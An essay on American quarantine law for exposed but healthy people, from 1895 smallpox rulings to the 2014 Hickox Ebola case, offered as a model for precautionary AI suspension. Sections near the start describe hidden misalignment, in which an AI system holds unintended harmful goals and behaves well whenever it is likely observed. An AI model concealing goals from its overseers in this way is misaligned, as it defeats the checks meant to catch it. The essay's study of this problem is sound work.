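# Quarantine of the exposed but asymptomatic as a model for precautionary AI suspension

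## What quarantine is, and what suspending an AI would mean

Quarantine is the separation of people who have had, or may have had, contact with a contagious disease but are not ill, to see whether they become ill. Governments use it before anyone can tell who carries the infection, so many of the people quarantined turn out to be healthy. Much of the American case law on quarantine consists of scattered older rulings and three disputes from 2014, when New Jersey, Maine and Connecticut restricted travelers returning from the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The New Jersey dispute concerned a nurse who had treated Ebola patients and had conflicting fever readings. In Maine the same nurse had no symptoms, and in Connecticut the travelers had no known contact with the disease.

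Training can leave an AI system with harmful goals that do not show in its behavior, and a developer or regulator may have grounds to suspect this of a particular system without being able to demonstrate it. Suspending an AI system on such grounds raises the same question as quarantine, which is when an authority may stop someone or something because of a danger that nobody can yet see.

### Exposure, incubation and illness

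Quarantine differs from isolation, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defines in *Legal Authorities for Isolation and Quarantine* as separating people who are ill with a contagious disease from people who are not. The two measures also require different evidence. Under CDC's *Interim U.S. Guidance for Monitoring and Movement of Persons* (2014), issued during the Ebola epidemic, isolation is for someone whom officials reasonably believe to be infected, which they can infer from symptoms together with some reason to think the person was exposed. Quarantine requires only a reasonable belief that the person was exposed. Because the person has no symptoms, the case for quarantine rests on where they have been and what they did there.

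Exposure is contact through which an infection could have passed, and many exposures do not lead to infection. The incubation period is the time from infection to first symptoms. Diseases differ in when an infected person can begin to infect others. Measles and COVID-19 can spread from people who do not yet feel ill, but according to a CDC fact sheet (2024), a person without signs or symptoms of Ebola does not pass on the virus. In US federal law, the precommunicable stage is the time between a possible exposure and the point at which a person could infect others. For Ebola, it lasts until symptoms appear.

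The same fact sheet gives Ebola's incubation period as 2 to 21 days, with an average of 8 to 10. Quarantine orders usually last the full 21 days. Most people who fall ill therefore do so well before quarantine ends, and someone still healthy on day 15 poses a much smaller risk than they did on day 5. According to the 2014 guidance, risk falls substantially after two weeks.

If people without symptoms cannot pass on Ebola, quarantine can only guard against what happens once symptoms begin. The first symptoms, which CDC's *Signs and Symptoms of Ebola Disease* calls "dry", include fever, aches and weakness, and are easy to mistake for a more common infection. Someone might take the fever for a cold and go to work. Vomiting and diarrhea come later. The protection quarantine adds depends on how soon the person or a health official would notice the symptoms.

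The main alternative to confinement is direct active monitoring, in which health officials check a person daily for fever and other symptoms. Under CDC's 2014 guidance, an official observed the person at least once a day, could make a second check by telephone, and discussed any plans to work or travel. Ordinary "active monitoring" was less intensive, with people taking their own temperature twice a day and reporting it.

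Laboratory tests also inform the decision, and their value depends on sensitivity, the share of infected people that a test detects. A test with 90 percent sensitivity finds 90 of every 100 infected people and wrongly clears the other ten.

Figures from Kenya give an idea of how many exposed people are infected. In *New Ebola travel rule kicks in for all passengers heading to US*, James (2026) reported in early November that health authorities had identified 135 contacts after a traveler from the Democratic Republic of the Congo became the country's first Ebola case in October 2026. Eight of the contacts, about 6 percent, later tested positive.

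### The 2014 epidemic and the American response

The Second Circuit's *Liberian Community Association v. Lamont* (2020), a federal appeals court ruling on Connecticut's quarantines, traces the Ebola epidemic to Guinea, where the first victim may have been a young boy who died in a forest village in December 2013. The World Health Organization announced an outbreak on March 23, 2014. Over the next twenty-two months, more than 28,000 people were diagnosed with Ebola and more than 11,000 died. Fewer than forty of the cases were outside Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

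*Mayhew V. Hickox*, Benjamin Dexter's note on the Maine case in the *Maine Law Review*, counts four Ebola diagnoses in the United States in 2014. A man who had flown from Liberia fell ill in Texas in September and infected two of the health workers who treated him in Dallas. He died, but both health workers recovered. The fourth patient, an aid worker for Doctors Without Borders who had returned from Guinea, was diagnosed in New York City in October and also recovered. The two Dallas health workers, the only people known to have caught the disease inside the country, had both been caring for a patient with symptoms.

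The public reacted far more strongly than these numbers warranted. Some politicians called for a complete ban on travel to and from the affected countries, and others for quarantine facilities at airports. Dexter complains of misinformation from both government and the press, but grants that the fear had some basis, since past outbreaks had killed around half of those infected and there was no cure.

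On October 24, 2014, Governors Andrew Cuomo of New York and Chris Christie of New Jersey announced additional screening at Kennedy and Newark airports. Anyone who had contact with an infected person in Liberia, Sierra Leone or Guinea would face mandatory quarantine. Other travelers from those countries would be actively monitored, and quarantined if the facts of the case called for it. That afternoon, New Jersey had decided to hold Kaci Hickox, a nurse returning from Sierra Leone. She was confined for about eighty hours, mostly in a hospital tent. In *Hickox v. Christie*, the federal ruling on her later suit, Judge Kevin McNulty (2016) expressed some sympathy with both sides, writing that Ebola is "a virus, not a malevolent magic spell", but that a state deserves some latitude in containing an often fatal disease.

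### The federal risk categories

On October 27, three days after the governors' announcement, CDC issued its revised guidance, which sorted people into four categories by exposure. Anyone in the top three who developed symptoms was to go straight into isolation for a medical evaluation. For people without symptoms, the advice depended on the category.

| Risk category | Typical exposures | Advice for a person without symptoms |
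|---|---|---|
| High | A needle-stick or unprotected contact with the body fluids of someone ill with Ebola; living with such a person and caring for them | Direct active monitoring for 21 days; no public transport, no crowded public places, no workplace without official approval |
| Some | Treating Ebola patients in a country with widespread transmission while wearing proper protective equipment; prolonged close contact with an ill person without it | Direct active monitoring for 21 days; further limits only after an assessment of the individual |
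| Low (but not zero) | A stay in such a country within the past 21 days with no known exposure; treating Ebola patients in the United States with proper equipment | Active monitoring for 21 days, direct for some; no limits on travel or work |
| No identifiable risk | Contact with someone who had no symptoms at the time; a stay in an affected country more than 21 days ago | Nothing |

Even people in the high category could be allowed to leave home. Someone with a needle-stick injury from an Ebola patient, for example, could get permission to jog in a park if they stayed three feet away from other people.

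A nurse who did the same work in the same protective equipment was in the "some" risk category after working in Sierra Leone but in the "low" category after working in an American hospital. So many health workers had caught Ebola in West Africa that CDC thought there had probably been unnoticed breaches in protection, and it applied the higher category to the whole group, even to a nurse who might have made no mistakes. Before adding restrictions for someone in the "some" category, though, CDC told officials to consider that person's individual circumstances, including how intense the exposure had been, how far into the 21 days the person was, whether they had kept to the monitoring, and how likely a planned activity was to expose others before the person could be isolated.

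The guidance was advisory, and states were free to be stricter. Under the guidance, officials issuing orders were also to provide for the restricted person's shelter, food and lost wages, and to protect that person's dignity and privacy.

American policy in 2026 restricts a much wider group of travelers. The present outbreak, which Congo declared in May, had produced 10,532 confirmed cases and 5,126 deaths there by November 1. CBS News' *U.S. citizens traveling in Congo must spend 21 days elsewhere before entering* describes a requirement that the government introduced in July. Since November 3, everyone boarding a flight to the United States has also had to sign a statement that they have not been in Congo in the previous 21 days. The order is due to run until December 18 and applies regardless of exposure. James reports that it covers even passengers who stopped at a Congolese airport and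 never left the plane. Under the 2014 guidance, a traveler with no known exposure would have been in the low category and free to fly, subject to monitoring.

A bar on boarding is not itself a quarantine order, but it can have much the same effect. In July, according to Reuters' *Aid group says seven Americans quarantining at Kenya Ebola facility* (2026), seven American aid workers who had been fighting the outbreak in Congo were quarantining in Kenya after the new restrictions took effect. Canada announced a three-week quarantine for returning travelers in May, and aid workers complain in Global News' *Ebola quarantine hindering response* that it gets in the way of the relief effort. Critics of the New York and New Jersey rules predicted this in 2014.

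### The legal terms

The authority to quarantine comes from the police power, a government's general authority to restrict individuals for the health, safety and welfare of the public. In the United States, this power belongs mainly to the states. The federal government relies instead on its constitutional power over commerce, and acts at the national border and on movement between states.

Due process limits that authority. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the Constitution forbid the government to take a person's life, liberty or property without it. Substantive due process requires the state to have a good enough reason to take away liberty at all. Procedural due process requires fair steps, such as notice and a hearing. To decide how much procedure a person is owed, courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistaken decision and the value of extra safeguards against it, and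 the government's interest, including cost.

People in quarantine have also invoked the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. An arrest usually requires probable cause, a reasonable factual basis for believing there are grounds for the arrest, which is well short of proof. Judges assess probable cause by considering the probabilities in the particular setting. The Second Circuit cited an earlier Supreme Court ruling that the facts needed to justify a health and safety inspection differ from those needed in a criminal investigation.

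Clear and convincing evidence is a standard of proof between "more likely than not", the rule in most civil suits, and "beyond a reasonable doubt", the rule in criminal trials. Maine's statute requires clear and convincing evidence before a court may restrict someone as a public health threat. The standard sets how sure a judge must be, but somebody still has to decide what the judge must be sure of. Officials in Kenya, for example, could have been almost certain that a contact had been exposed and still have put the chance of infection at around 6 percent.

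Quarantine statutes in Maine and Connecticut require officials to use the least restrictive measure, which is the one that limits liberty least while still protecting the public. An official there may not confine a person if daily checks would protect the public equally well.

Officials who are later sued over a quarantine can claim qualified immunity, a US rule that they pay no damages unless they violated a right already clearly established in law. The rule protects "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law", a phrase McNulty quotes from an earlier case. A court can grant immunity without deciding whether the official respected the Constitution, so a failed claim for damages is weak evidence that a quarantine was lawful.

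### Suspending an AI system

An AI system is misaligned if it has goals or dispositions that its developers did not intend and that could cause harm. The misalignment is hidden if it does not show in the system's observed behavior. This can happen because the situation that would trigger it has never arisen, or because the system behaves well whenever it is likely to be observed.

Suspension is a temporary halt to an AI system's operation. The developer keeps the system's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds, so that it can be restarted later. Suspension is the closest counterpart to quarantine among the measures a developer or regulator could take, because deleting the weights would be permanent and retraining would alter the system.

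Some of the medical vocabulary carries over. Exposure, for an AI model, means training that could have passed on a harmful disposition, such as training on text from another model that later proved to be misaligned. The sensitivity of a test for misalignment is the share of misaligned models that it detects. Halting a model that has already acted on a harmful goal resembles isolation, and few people would object to it. Quarantine is closer to halting a model that behaves well because of its training history. The incubation period is harder to translate, because nobody has established how long a model must behave well before it can be presumed safe.

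No AI system currently has a legal right against suspension. Developers may pause their own models without owing the models anything, and if a regulator orders a halt, only the company can legally object. Developers and regulators already have to decide how much suspicion justifies a suspension. What a suspended system could demand by right will remain hypothetical unless a legislature or court gives some AI system a protected interest in continuing to run.

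## Early court rulings on confining healthy people, 1895 to 1963

Before the Ebola quarantines of 2014, the closest American precedent for confining a healthy traveler was a New York case involving smallpox. JTA's *American Visitor from Israel Isolated as Possible Carrier of Smallpox* describes the traveler, Ellen Siegel, as a 69-year-old American living in Israel. She arrived with her husband on July 25, 1963, to visit their children, after a four-day stop in Stockholm. Swedish authorities had declared the city infected in May. CDC's *Smallpox -- Stockholm, Sweden, 1963* (1963) reports that a seaman back from Indonesia had apparently started the outbreak.

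Federal health officers confined Siegel, who had no valid vaccination certificate, to a Public Health Service hospital on Staten Island for 14 days, the incubation period they used for smallpox. The regulations called this isolation, but the CDC would now call it quarantine. Her daughter petitioned for habeas corpus, which requires a jailer to justify a detention to a judge. In *United States v. Shinnick* (1963), Judge John Dooling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York refused to release Siegel.

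The evidence that Siegel had been exposed to the virus was thin. Stockholm's last known patient had gone into isolation on June 22, a month before her visit. Doctors had suspected a later case in someone who passed through Stockholm in mid-July, but it turned out to be eczema. Under World Health Organization regulations, a city could lose its infected status 28 days after the isolation of its last case. By that count Stockholm qualified on July 20, the day before Siegel arrived. Dooling declined to apply the 28-day rule himself. Only the Swedish authorities could lift the declaration, and they also had to be satisfied that preventive measures were in place. He thought it "idle and dangerous" for a judge to overrule them based on one date.

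The regulations let officials isolate a "suspect", meaning someone the medical officer thought had been exposed and could spread the disease. Surveillance was the normal measure, and isolation could replace it only if the officer considered the risk "exceptionally serious". Three doctors testified that they were concerned about Siegel. Her only successful vaccination was 63 years earlier, when she started school, and every later attempt, most recently on May 31, had failed to produce a reaction.

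Dooling rejected the argument that the doctors had no evidence of exposure. He wrote that they could not ignore the four days in which she could have been exposed, or the fact that "no one on earth could know for fourteen days" whether she had been. Her failed vaccinations also left her unusually likely to catch smallpox and pass it on. Lawyers insist on positive evidence, but a health officer had to look for reassurance and act if there was none. Dooling would overrule the doctors only on "a reliable showing of error". He was satisfied that they had acted in good faith and had treated the few other travelers in her position the same way.

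Nobody could know whether any given passenger from Stockholm had been infected. Siegel's vaccination record set her apart, and Dooling found the doctors' distinction between her and her husband well reasoned. The ruling is therefore good authority for confining someone who had both an opportunity for exposure and a particular susceptibility, but weaker authority for confining someone who had only the opportunity. The standard of review also left Siegel very little to argue, because she had to show that the doctors were wrong about a risk that, by Dooling's own account, nobody could yet measure.

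### Brooklyn's unvaccinated deliverymen

Dooling cited no earlier quarantine case. The best-known one from New York had arisen in Brooklyn, and it pointed the other way.

Colgrove (2004) recounts the history behind it in *Between Persuasion and Compulsion*. Brooklyn, then a separate city, recorded 459 cases of smallpox and 102 deaths in 1894. New York had no law requiring adults to accept vaccination, so the city's health commissioner, Z. Taylor Emery, used quarantine to pressure them. His written rules allowed vaccinators to quarantine infected houses until everyone inside agreed to be vaccinated. In practice, vaccinators went beyond these rules. They tried to vaccinate the McCauleys, a couple in their sixties with a grown son, because of a case a block away. When the family refused, police guarded their doors and local grocers were ordered not to deliver food. The family escaped through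 a hole in a closet wall and fled to New Jersey, but returned three days later and accepted vaccination.

William Smith and others who ran a delivery business went to court instead. In a statement quoted in *In re Smith*, a decision of the New York Supreme Court (a lower court in that state), Emery gave refusal of vaccination as the reason for holding each of them. The case reached the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, which ruled for Smith in *Matter of Smith* (1895).

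The state's health law allowed officials to isolate people "infected with or exposed to" a contagious disease. Judge Gray read exposure to mean "the actual fact and not a mere possibility". Emery had alleged that the business ran partly through one of the worst-infected parts of the city, that it might carry goods from infected places, and that the men might catch smallpox and spread it. Gray answered that these were only possibilities, and that Emery had to show facts that justified his order but had shown none.

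By that reading, four days in Stockholm might not have counted as exposure either. Two differences help reconcile the rulings. Gray was interpreting a statute that required officials to establish exposure as a fact, whereas under the regulations in Siegel's case, the test was whether a medical officer considered her exposed. The two confinements also served different purposes. Siegel would be released after 14 days if she stayed well, but Emery had declared that anyone who refused vaccination would stay in quarantine "until he consents", a period unrelated to how long smallpox takes to appear.

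*Smith* is a limited precedent for the same reason. Gray found only that New York's legislature had not authorized quarantine on a mere possibility, not that the Constitution forbids it. He added that officials in an emergency should have some reasonable latitude on the facts.

### The healthy passenger in *Jacobson*

The most influential words on confining healthy people come from a vaccination case, *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). In 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered vaccination for all residents who had not been successfully vaccinated in the past five years. A man named Jacobson refused, and a court fined him five dollars. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law.

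Justice Harlan reasoned that a community may defend itself against an epidemic, and he gave examples of what a government may already do to people against their will. It can draft them into the army. It can also "in some circumstances" quarantine a citizen who arrives on a ship that had yellow fever or cholera aboard during the voyage, even if he is "apparently free from disease himself". He can be held until a diligent inspection shows that the danger has passed.

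The Court did not need this example to decide the case, because Jacobson faced a small fine, not quarantine. The example is therefore a dictum, a remark that does not bind later courts as a ruling on the actual dispute would. It was also cautious. Harlan's passenger had traveled with people who had the disease, and Harlan did not say which circumstances would justify detention or how long it could last.

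*Jacobson* also allows courts to strike down a health law that has "no real or substantial relation" to protecting the public, or that is "beyond all question, a plain, palpable invasion of rights". Few laws fail that test. Harlan framed it for statutes, however, and a quarantine order usually concerns one person. He also wrote that courts might have to step in if officials used a valid power on particular people in an "arbitrary, unreasonable manner", or went far beyond what safety required.

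Both federal rulings on the 2014 quarantines relied on the ship passage. McNulty quoted it while acknowledging that it was dicta, and the Second Circuit wrote that lower courts owe "great deference" even to the Supreme Court's dicta. The Second Circuit added that the Supreme Court had not addressed the due process limits on a state's power over infectious disease since *Jacobson*, which helps explain why both courts relied on a single sentence of dicta.

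Gatter (2018), in *Three Lost Ebola Facts and Public Health Legal Preparedness*, faults two federal trial judges on medical grounds for reasoning from yellow fever, cholera and smallpox to Ebola. Mosquitoes carry yellow fever between people, cholera spreads through water and food, and smallpox can spread by coughing and sneezing. Ebola requires direct contact with the body fluids of someone who is ill, which healthy people can avoid much more easily. The objection is strong. Being aboard a ship with cholera is fair evidence of exposure, since everyone may have drunk the same water, but being in a country with Ebola is much weaker evidence.

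### How much suspicion is enough

Several other rulings on confinement based on suspicion concern women whom police accused of prostitution and health officers therefore suspected of having venereal disease. The women refused to be examined, and officials held them until they agreed. An examination could show within days whether a woman was infected, whereas Siegel could only wait.

In *In re Shepard* (1921), a California appeals court ordered the release of Irene Shepard, whom a health officer had sent to a hospital after her arrest. Three sailors had told a deputy sheriff that there were "some girls" at her house. The deputy went there and asked whether she would have sex with him for money, and by his account she agreed. Officers later arrested her without a warrant. State law let the health officer act against people he had "reason to believe" were infected, but the court said this required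 "more than a mere suspicion." The evidence, even if true, suggested that she had offered to sell sex but gave little reason to think she was ill.

A few months later, Los Angeles health officials tried to fill that gap with a statistic, saying that in their experience more than 90 percent of women caught in acts of prostitution were infected. They were holding a Mrs. Arata, whom police had arrested after she allegedly took money from an undercover officer. She had posted bail, but the jailer would not release her without a medical examination. In *In re Arata* (1921), the California Court of Appeal accepted that such a figure could make infection "reasonably probable" for a prostitute. It still freed Arata because the officials had not proved that she was one. To do so, they needed a conviction or sufficient evidence presented to the court, not just a criminal charge.

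Under *Arata*, officials must first prove the fact that puts a person in a high-risk group, and then show that members of the group are likely to be infected. The court would not let officials assume the first, however good their figures on the second. It also gave examples of evidence that would be enough without statistics, such as proof that the person had been exposed or had infected someone else.

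Officials could meet this standard when they had evidence. The California Courts of Appeal (1923) later cited *Arata* in keeping a woman in quarantine after testimony that she ran a brothel and worked in it. By contrast, an officer in *In Re Martin*, a 1948 case from Stockton, California, conceded that he had only "a general suspicion" that the women might be infected. The quarantine order for one of them did not name the disease.

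Courts elsewhere required less to justify confinement. In *People ex rel. Baker v. Strautz* (1944), a case before the Illinois Supreme Court, police in East St. Louis had arrested two women for soliciting. The next day, a justice of the peace ordered them held without bail for examination, under a law covering any defendant who "may be suffering" from a venereal disease. The court said that the law required evidence for a reasonable suspicion, then found that evidence in the charges. It also mentioned the need to protect the soldiers and war workers nearby. However, the women had conceded that the arrests and charges were proper, and they offered almost no argument beyond calling the law unconstitutional.

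In *Reynolds v. McNichols* (1973), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit upheld a similar ordinance in Denver. It allowed police to jail people arrested for certain offenses, including prostitution, for the roughly 48 hours an examination took. Roxanne Reynolds had instead accepted the city's offer to let her leave at once if she took penicillin without an examination. The court considered it "of crucial significance" that she was an admitted prostitute, and a city clinic had once found that she had gonorrhea. Her case would probably have satisfied the California court too. However, the Tenth Circuit listed *Arata* among the decisions upholding such detentions, even though the California court had released the woman in that case.

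McNulty later relied on *Reynolds* as a precedent for the New Jersey quarantine but dated the ruling 1993, twenty years too late, which makes the case law look more recent than it is.

### The healthy carrier

Some people can spread an infection without ever feeling ill. The leading early case on such carriers is *People ex rel. Barmore v. Robertson* (1922), also from the Illinois Supreme Court. Jennie Barmore ran a boardinghouse in Chicago. After reports that several of her former boarders had had typhoid fever, the health department put a warning placard on her house. She had never had the disease, but samples she agreed to give contained large numbers of typhoid bacteria. Officials confined her to her home, allowed her to cook only for her husband, and barred anyone without immunity to typhoid from entering.

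The court upheld the restrictions. It said officials could quarantine a person who was not sick and did not have to wait until a carrier had infected someone. It also cited *Shepard* for the rule that mere suspicion is not enough. Officials clearly had more than suspicion in Barmore's case, because the laboratory had found the bacteria.

Barmore and Siegel both felt well, but the authorities knew that Barmore was infected and were unsure only whether she would infect anyone else, whereas they did not know whether Siegel was infected. *Robertson* is therefore poor support for confining people who have only been exposed, even though the court used the word "quarantine" and spoke of people who were not sick. The court did not decide whether officials could force an apparently healthy person to take the test, because Barmore had agreed to it.

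Siegel's confinement also had a fixed end, while Barmore's could have lasted for life. The court said that the right to enforce health regulations ends when they are no longer necessary, but doctors in 1922 could not cure typhoid carriers, and carriers could stop shedding bacteria for years and then start again.

### Specific facts and mere suspicion

Most of these courts agreed that officials may not confine someone on mere suspicion, but that principle does not predict their rulings very well. The evidence against Arata was similar to that against the two women in East St. Louis. Each case involved an arrest for soliciting and no medical findings, but one court ordered Arata's release and the other allowed the women's detention to continue.

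The burden of proof explains more, because a rule against confining people on mere suspicion protects them only if a court makes officials prove the facts behind their suspicion. In *Smith* and *Arata*, officials had to prove those facts and lost because they could not. In *Strautz*, the court relied on the charges for them. In *Shinnick*, nobody disputed that Siegel had been in Stockholm without a certificate, and she had to show that the doctors had misjudged the risk.

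Even a proven fact may be weak evidence that a person is infected. Arata's alleged occupation mattered because of the infection rate that officials claimed for a whole group, and the court did not ask how they had arrived at it. Nobody quantified Siegel's risk. JTA reported 25 cases in the Stockholm outbreak, but none of the patients was known to have still been at large when she visited, so her chance of infection must have been very small. If Dooling had asked whether infection was "reasonably probable", as the California court did, he would have had to release her. The Kenyan figures suggest that, under the same test, most people exposed to Ebola would go free.

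*Shinnick* avoids this result because Dooling asked about the opportunity for exposure and gave great weight to the harm a mistake could do. That approach is defensible, since a small chance of releasing someone with smallpox into New York may justify two weeks in a hospital when the same chance of a treatable infection would not. But none of these courts set a minimum probability of infection, and without one the argument would cover almost anyone who had visited an infected city.

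### Prejudice in the precedents

Many of the people in these cases belonged to groups that officials already distrusted. Colgrove quotes a Brooklyn health department report that blamed tenement dwellers for their "careless" habits, and another that attributed "unwholesome heredity" to men in lodging houses. In *Jew Ho v. Williamson* (1900), a federal court struck down a plague quarantine in San Francisco because it targeted Chinese residents. McNulty acknowledged "a lamentable tinge of xenophobia" in the old cases, but the parties before him had not raised the issue.

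In the venereal disease cases, prejudice could serve as evidence. The Wichita official in *Welch v. Shepherd* (1948) justified holding a woman for examination partly on the grounds that she had been drunk in disreputable places, in the company of disreputable men, and out on the streets at hours when "women of good reputation are not found". The Tenth Circuit listed the case among those that supported Denver's ordinance. It also saw no reason for the city to have examined the men police found with Reynolds, because it considered her, rather than her customers, the potential source of disease.

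This history weakens the argument for deferring to officials who act in good faith. An official can sincerely believe that immigrants or women who drink are dangerous, and a court that asks only about sincerity will not catch the mistake. Dooling at least had medical facts, since the record showed that Siegel's vaccinations had failed, which bore directly on whether she could catch smallpox.

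## New Jersey 2014: eighty hours in a hospital tent

In 1963, Ellen Siegel's doctors could only wait to see whether she developed smallpox. When New Jersey confined Kaci Hickox in 2014, its officials had conflicting results from thermometers and blood tests. A forehead thermometer repeatedly showed a fever that an oral thermometer did not, and two blood tests found no Ebola. It was unclear whether she was ill or even had symptoms, and the judge who heard her later suit relied on that uncertainty when he dismissed her constitutional claims.

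Almost all the facts come from Hickox. The officials she sued asked McNulty to dismiss the case before either side had presented evidence, and at that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. His account follows the *Verified Complaint* (2015) that the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey and private lawyers filed for her.

### Friday to Monday

Hickox had led the medical team at an Ebola treatment unit in Bo, Sierra Leone, from September 23 to October 22. According to the complaint, she wore full protective equipment whenever she touched a patient with Ebola and never had a needle-stick injury or a splash of infectious fluid. On her way home she spent two days in Brussels, where nobody restricted her movements.

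Governor Christie announced an Ebola Preparedness Plan for New Jersey on the day Kaci Hickox left Sierra Leone. Under the plan, travelers with symptoms would go straight to a hospital. For travelers without symptoms but with some risk of exposure, the state health department would decide whether to impose quarantine. Those quarantined would stay at home if they lived within 100 miles of Newark airport, and otherwise in temporary housing.

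Hickox landed at about 12:30 p.m. on Friday, October 24, and told the immigration officer where she had been. Her temperature at CDC's airport quarantine station was a normal 98.6°F. Several people questioned her for about 90 minutes and, according to the complaint, CDC's risk assessment cleared her. At about 3:00 p.m. Gary Ludwig, who ran the state's communicable disease service, told her by phone that the department had decided to quarantine her. She objected that she had no symptoms.

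Nobody had recorded a fever by then. Later that afternoon or early in the evening, a woman at the station scanned Hickox's forehead with a temporal thermometer and told her she had one. Hickox replied that her face was flushed with frustration and that she did not trust the device. At about 6:00 p.m. an ambulance took her to University Hospital in Newark, escorted by about eight police cars. Staff put her in an isolation tent that had a portable toilet but no shower, and the two kinds of thermometer continued to give different readings.

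| Time on October 24 | Forehead reading | Oral reading |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival at the airport | 98.6°F | None |
| Late afternoon or early evening, airport | Fever (no figure given) | None |
| Arrival at the hospital, after 6:00 p.m. | 101.1°F | 99.1°F |
| Shortly afterward | 102°F | No fever |
| 8:30 p.m. | None | 98.1°F |
| 9:50 p.m. | 100.5°F | 98.2°F |
| 11:30 p.m. and the following hour | 99.5°F | 98°F, then 98.6°F |

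The ACLU of New Jersey gives 100.4°F as the benchmark for a fever caused by infection, and none of her oral readings came near it. According to the complaint, an infectious disease doctor who examined her and the medical director of the state's communicable disease service both doubted the forehead readings and called oral readings the "gold standard". However, the normal reading on her arrival had also come from a forehead thermometer, so these devices did not always read high. After Friday night, her temperature never rose above 99.5°F with either kind of thermometer.

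Sometime on Friday, the state health commissioner, Mary O'Dowd, signed an order for Hickox's quarantine and isolation. It stated that she had had contact with infected people as recently as October 20, that she was at high risk of exposure, and that she had developed a fever at the airport. The department could not rule out infection. The order required her to stay in the hospital until tests showed that she did not have Ebola and doctors determined that she posed no immediate danger. After that, she would remain in quarantine wherever O'Dowd thought appropriate, and the order gave no release date.

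O'Dowd received the first blood result, a negative from New York City's public health laboratory, at 3:14 a.m. on Saturday. Five hours later, a state epidemiologist nevertheless recommended keeping Hickox in isolation and observing her for 72 hours. That afternoon Christie publicly called her "obviously ill", and CDC's laboratory reported a second negative result. At about 4:00 p.m., 25 hours after Ludwig's call, Hickox found a copy of the order on a portable hand-washing station in her tent. When she asked Christopher Rinn, an assistant health commissioner, what would happen to her, he had no answer.

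On Sunday morning Hickox asked to see her lawyer, and late that afternoon two of her lawyers spoke to her through the tent window. On Monday at about 11 a.m., hospital staff walked into the tent without protective gear, shook her hand and told her she was free to go. She left the hospital at about 1:30 p.m. Emergency medical technicians drove her to Maine, where officials soon sought to quarantine her again.

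By then she had spent 73 hours in New Jersey, about 67 of them at the hospital. The usual figure of 80 hours apparently includes the drive, during which the complaint alleges she was still in custody.

### What counts as exposure

The state relied mainly on a regulation, the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Isolation and quarantine for communicable disease*, which lets health officials quarantine, by written order, "any person who has been exposed to a communicable disease". The restriction must be medically or epidemiologically necessary to prevent the disease from spreading and may not outlast the incubation period, a limit of 21 days for Ebola. The rule does not define exposure or specify how likely infection must be.

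Hickox argued that the rule required actual exposure, whereas O'Dowd's order mentioned only a high risk of it. The ACLU of New Jersey's *Brief in Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* cited the 1895 ruling in which New York's highest court had drawn the same distinction and freed Brooklyn's unvaccinated deliverymen. McNulty answered that a New York case does not define a term in a New Jersey regulation. He reasoned that Hickox had worked close to Ebola patients, and that officials did not have to assume she had followed every precaution or that the precautions always worked. He cited the CDC's concern about unnoticed breaches in protection among health workers in West Africa.

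On that reasoning, exposure can itself be a matter of probability. For Hickox to be infected, her protection had to have failed without her noticing, and the failure had to have let the virus through. Neither O'Dowd nor McNulty estimated how likely either event was.

Her lawyers also argued that quarantine could not be "necessary" because people without symptoms cannot pass on Ebola. McNulty did not analyze necessity separately. This omission is significant because necessity is the part of the rule that would distinguish Ebola from a disease that spreads before symptoms appear.

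The order also departed from the wording of the state's quarantine statute, as the ACLU of New Jersey pointed out. The statute allows the department to enforce quarantine "wherever deemed necessary", but the order said "whenever". Another provision allows officials to remove an infected person to a suitable place. The order cited the regulation alongside the statute and extended this power to people who had only been exposed.

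### Suing the officials

Hickox sued Christie, O'Dowd, Rinn and Ludwig personally under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people claim damages from state officials who violate their constitutional rights. The officials claimed qualified immunity. McNulty focused, as both sides had, on whether earlier law had clearly established the rights she invoked. Hickox could therefore lose on any point earlier cases had left in doubt, even if she was right about the Constitution.

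McNulty read *Jacobson* and *Shinnick* as allowing officials wide discretion over apparently healthy travelers, and neither side had found a ruling against a quarantine on facts close to Hickox's. She therefore relied on the law of civil commitment, which covers confining people against their will because of mental illness, and where courts have developed much stronger protections. Her lawyers argued that the loss of liberty is the same, and that a federal court in New York had already applied commitment standards to a tuberculosis patient in 2003.

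McNulty thought the comparison was imperfect, because commitment can last for years and the state had held Hickox for a weekend at the border. He still reviewed the commitment cases and found that a reasonable official would not have known from them that her quarantine was unlawful.

### Risk of infection and the disputed fever

For the Fourth Amendment claim, he asked whether officials had probable cause to believe that New Jersey's rule applied to her. A reasonable official could have thought so, because she had cared for Ebola patients in a country with a severe epidemic until a few days earlier. McNulty acknowledged that exposure does not always lead to infection, but he wrote that the law authorizes temporary quarantine because of the risk of infection, without proof that the person is infected.

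He also followed a 1992 appeals court ruling on psychiatric detention, under which a short detention requires less evidence than a long one and greater potential harm strengthens the case for detention. Both considerations favored the state, since the confinement was brief and Ebola is often fatal. But as in the Siegel case, the court set no minimum probability of infection.

The timing of the fever made the claim harder to dismiss. Probable cause depends on what officials know when they act, and the state had accepted in its brief that later events do not affect it. According to the ACLU of New Jersey, an email sent at 5:35 p.m. on Friday confirmed that the department had decided on quarantine while Hickox had no symptoms and no raised temperature. Her lawyers concluded that the later readings were irrelevant.

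McNulty did not rule separately on the hours before the first fever reading. He justified the initial decision mainly by Hickox's work in Sierra Leone and the continued detention mainly by the fever, but he based his conclusion on all the facts together. The ruling is therefore much better authority for holding an exposed person who may have a fever than for confining someone on exposure alone.

He also gave the fever readings more weight than the complaint supported. He wrote that the fever remained unexplained, although Hickox had said that the forehead thermometer was inaccurate and that she was flushed, and one of the doctors had agreed with her on both points. Because he had to read the allegations in the plaintiff's favor, he should at least have addressed that evidence. He was more persuasive in reasoning that officials did not have to trust one thermometer and disregard the other,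 and that ignoring signs of fever in someone who had just been treating Ebola patients could have been reckless.

That answer fits Friday evening better than the rest of the weekend, because from early Saturday the hospital's notes described Hickox as having no fever or other symptoms. McNulty accepted that officials could still want to see whether she got worse. He declined to consider whether a negative blood test so early is definitive, because he could not settle that medical dispute without evidence.

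### Assessment, alternatives and duration

Hickox claimed that the state had confined her under a blanket policy without assessing her individually. Her lawyers pointed to the mandatory quarantine that Christie and Governor Cuomo had announced that Friday. McNulty assumed, without deciding, that she had a right to an individual assessment, and found that she had received one. Officials had questioned her at length and taken her temperature before deciding, and the order named her. She did not allege that the state had held any other health worker at Newark.

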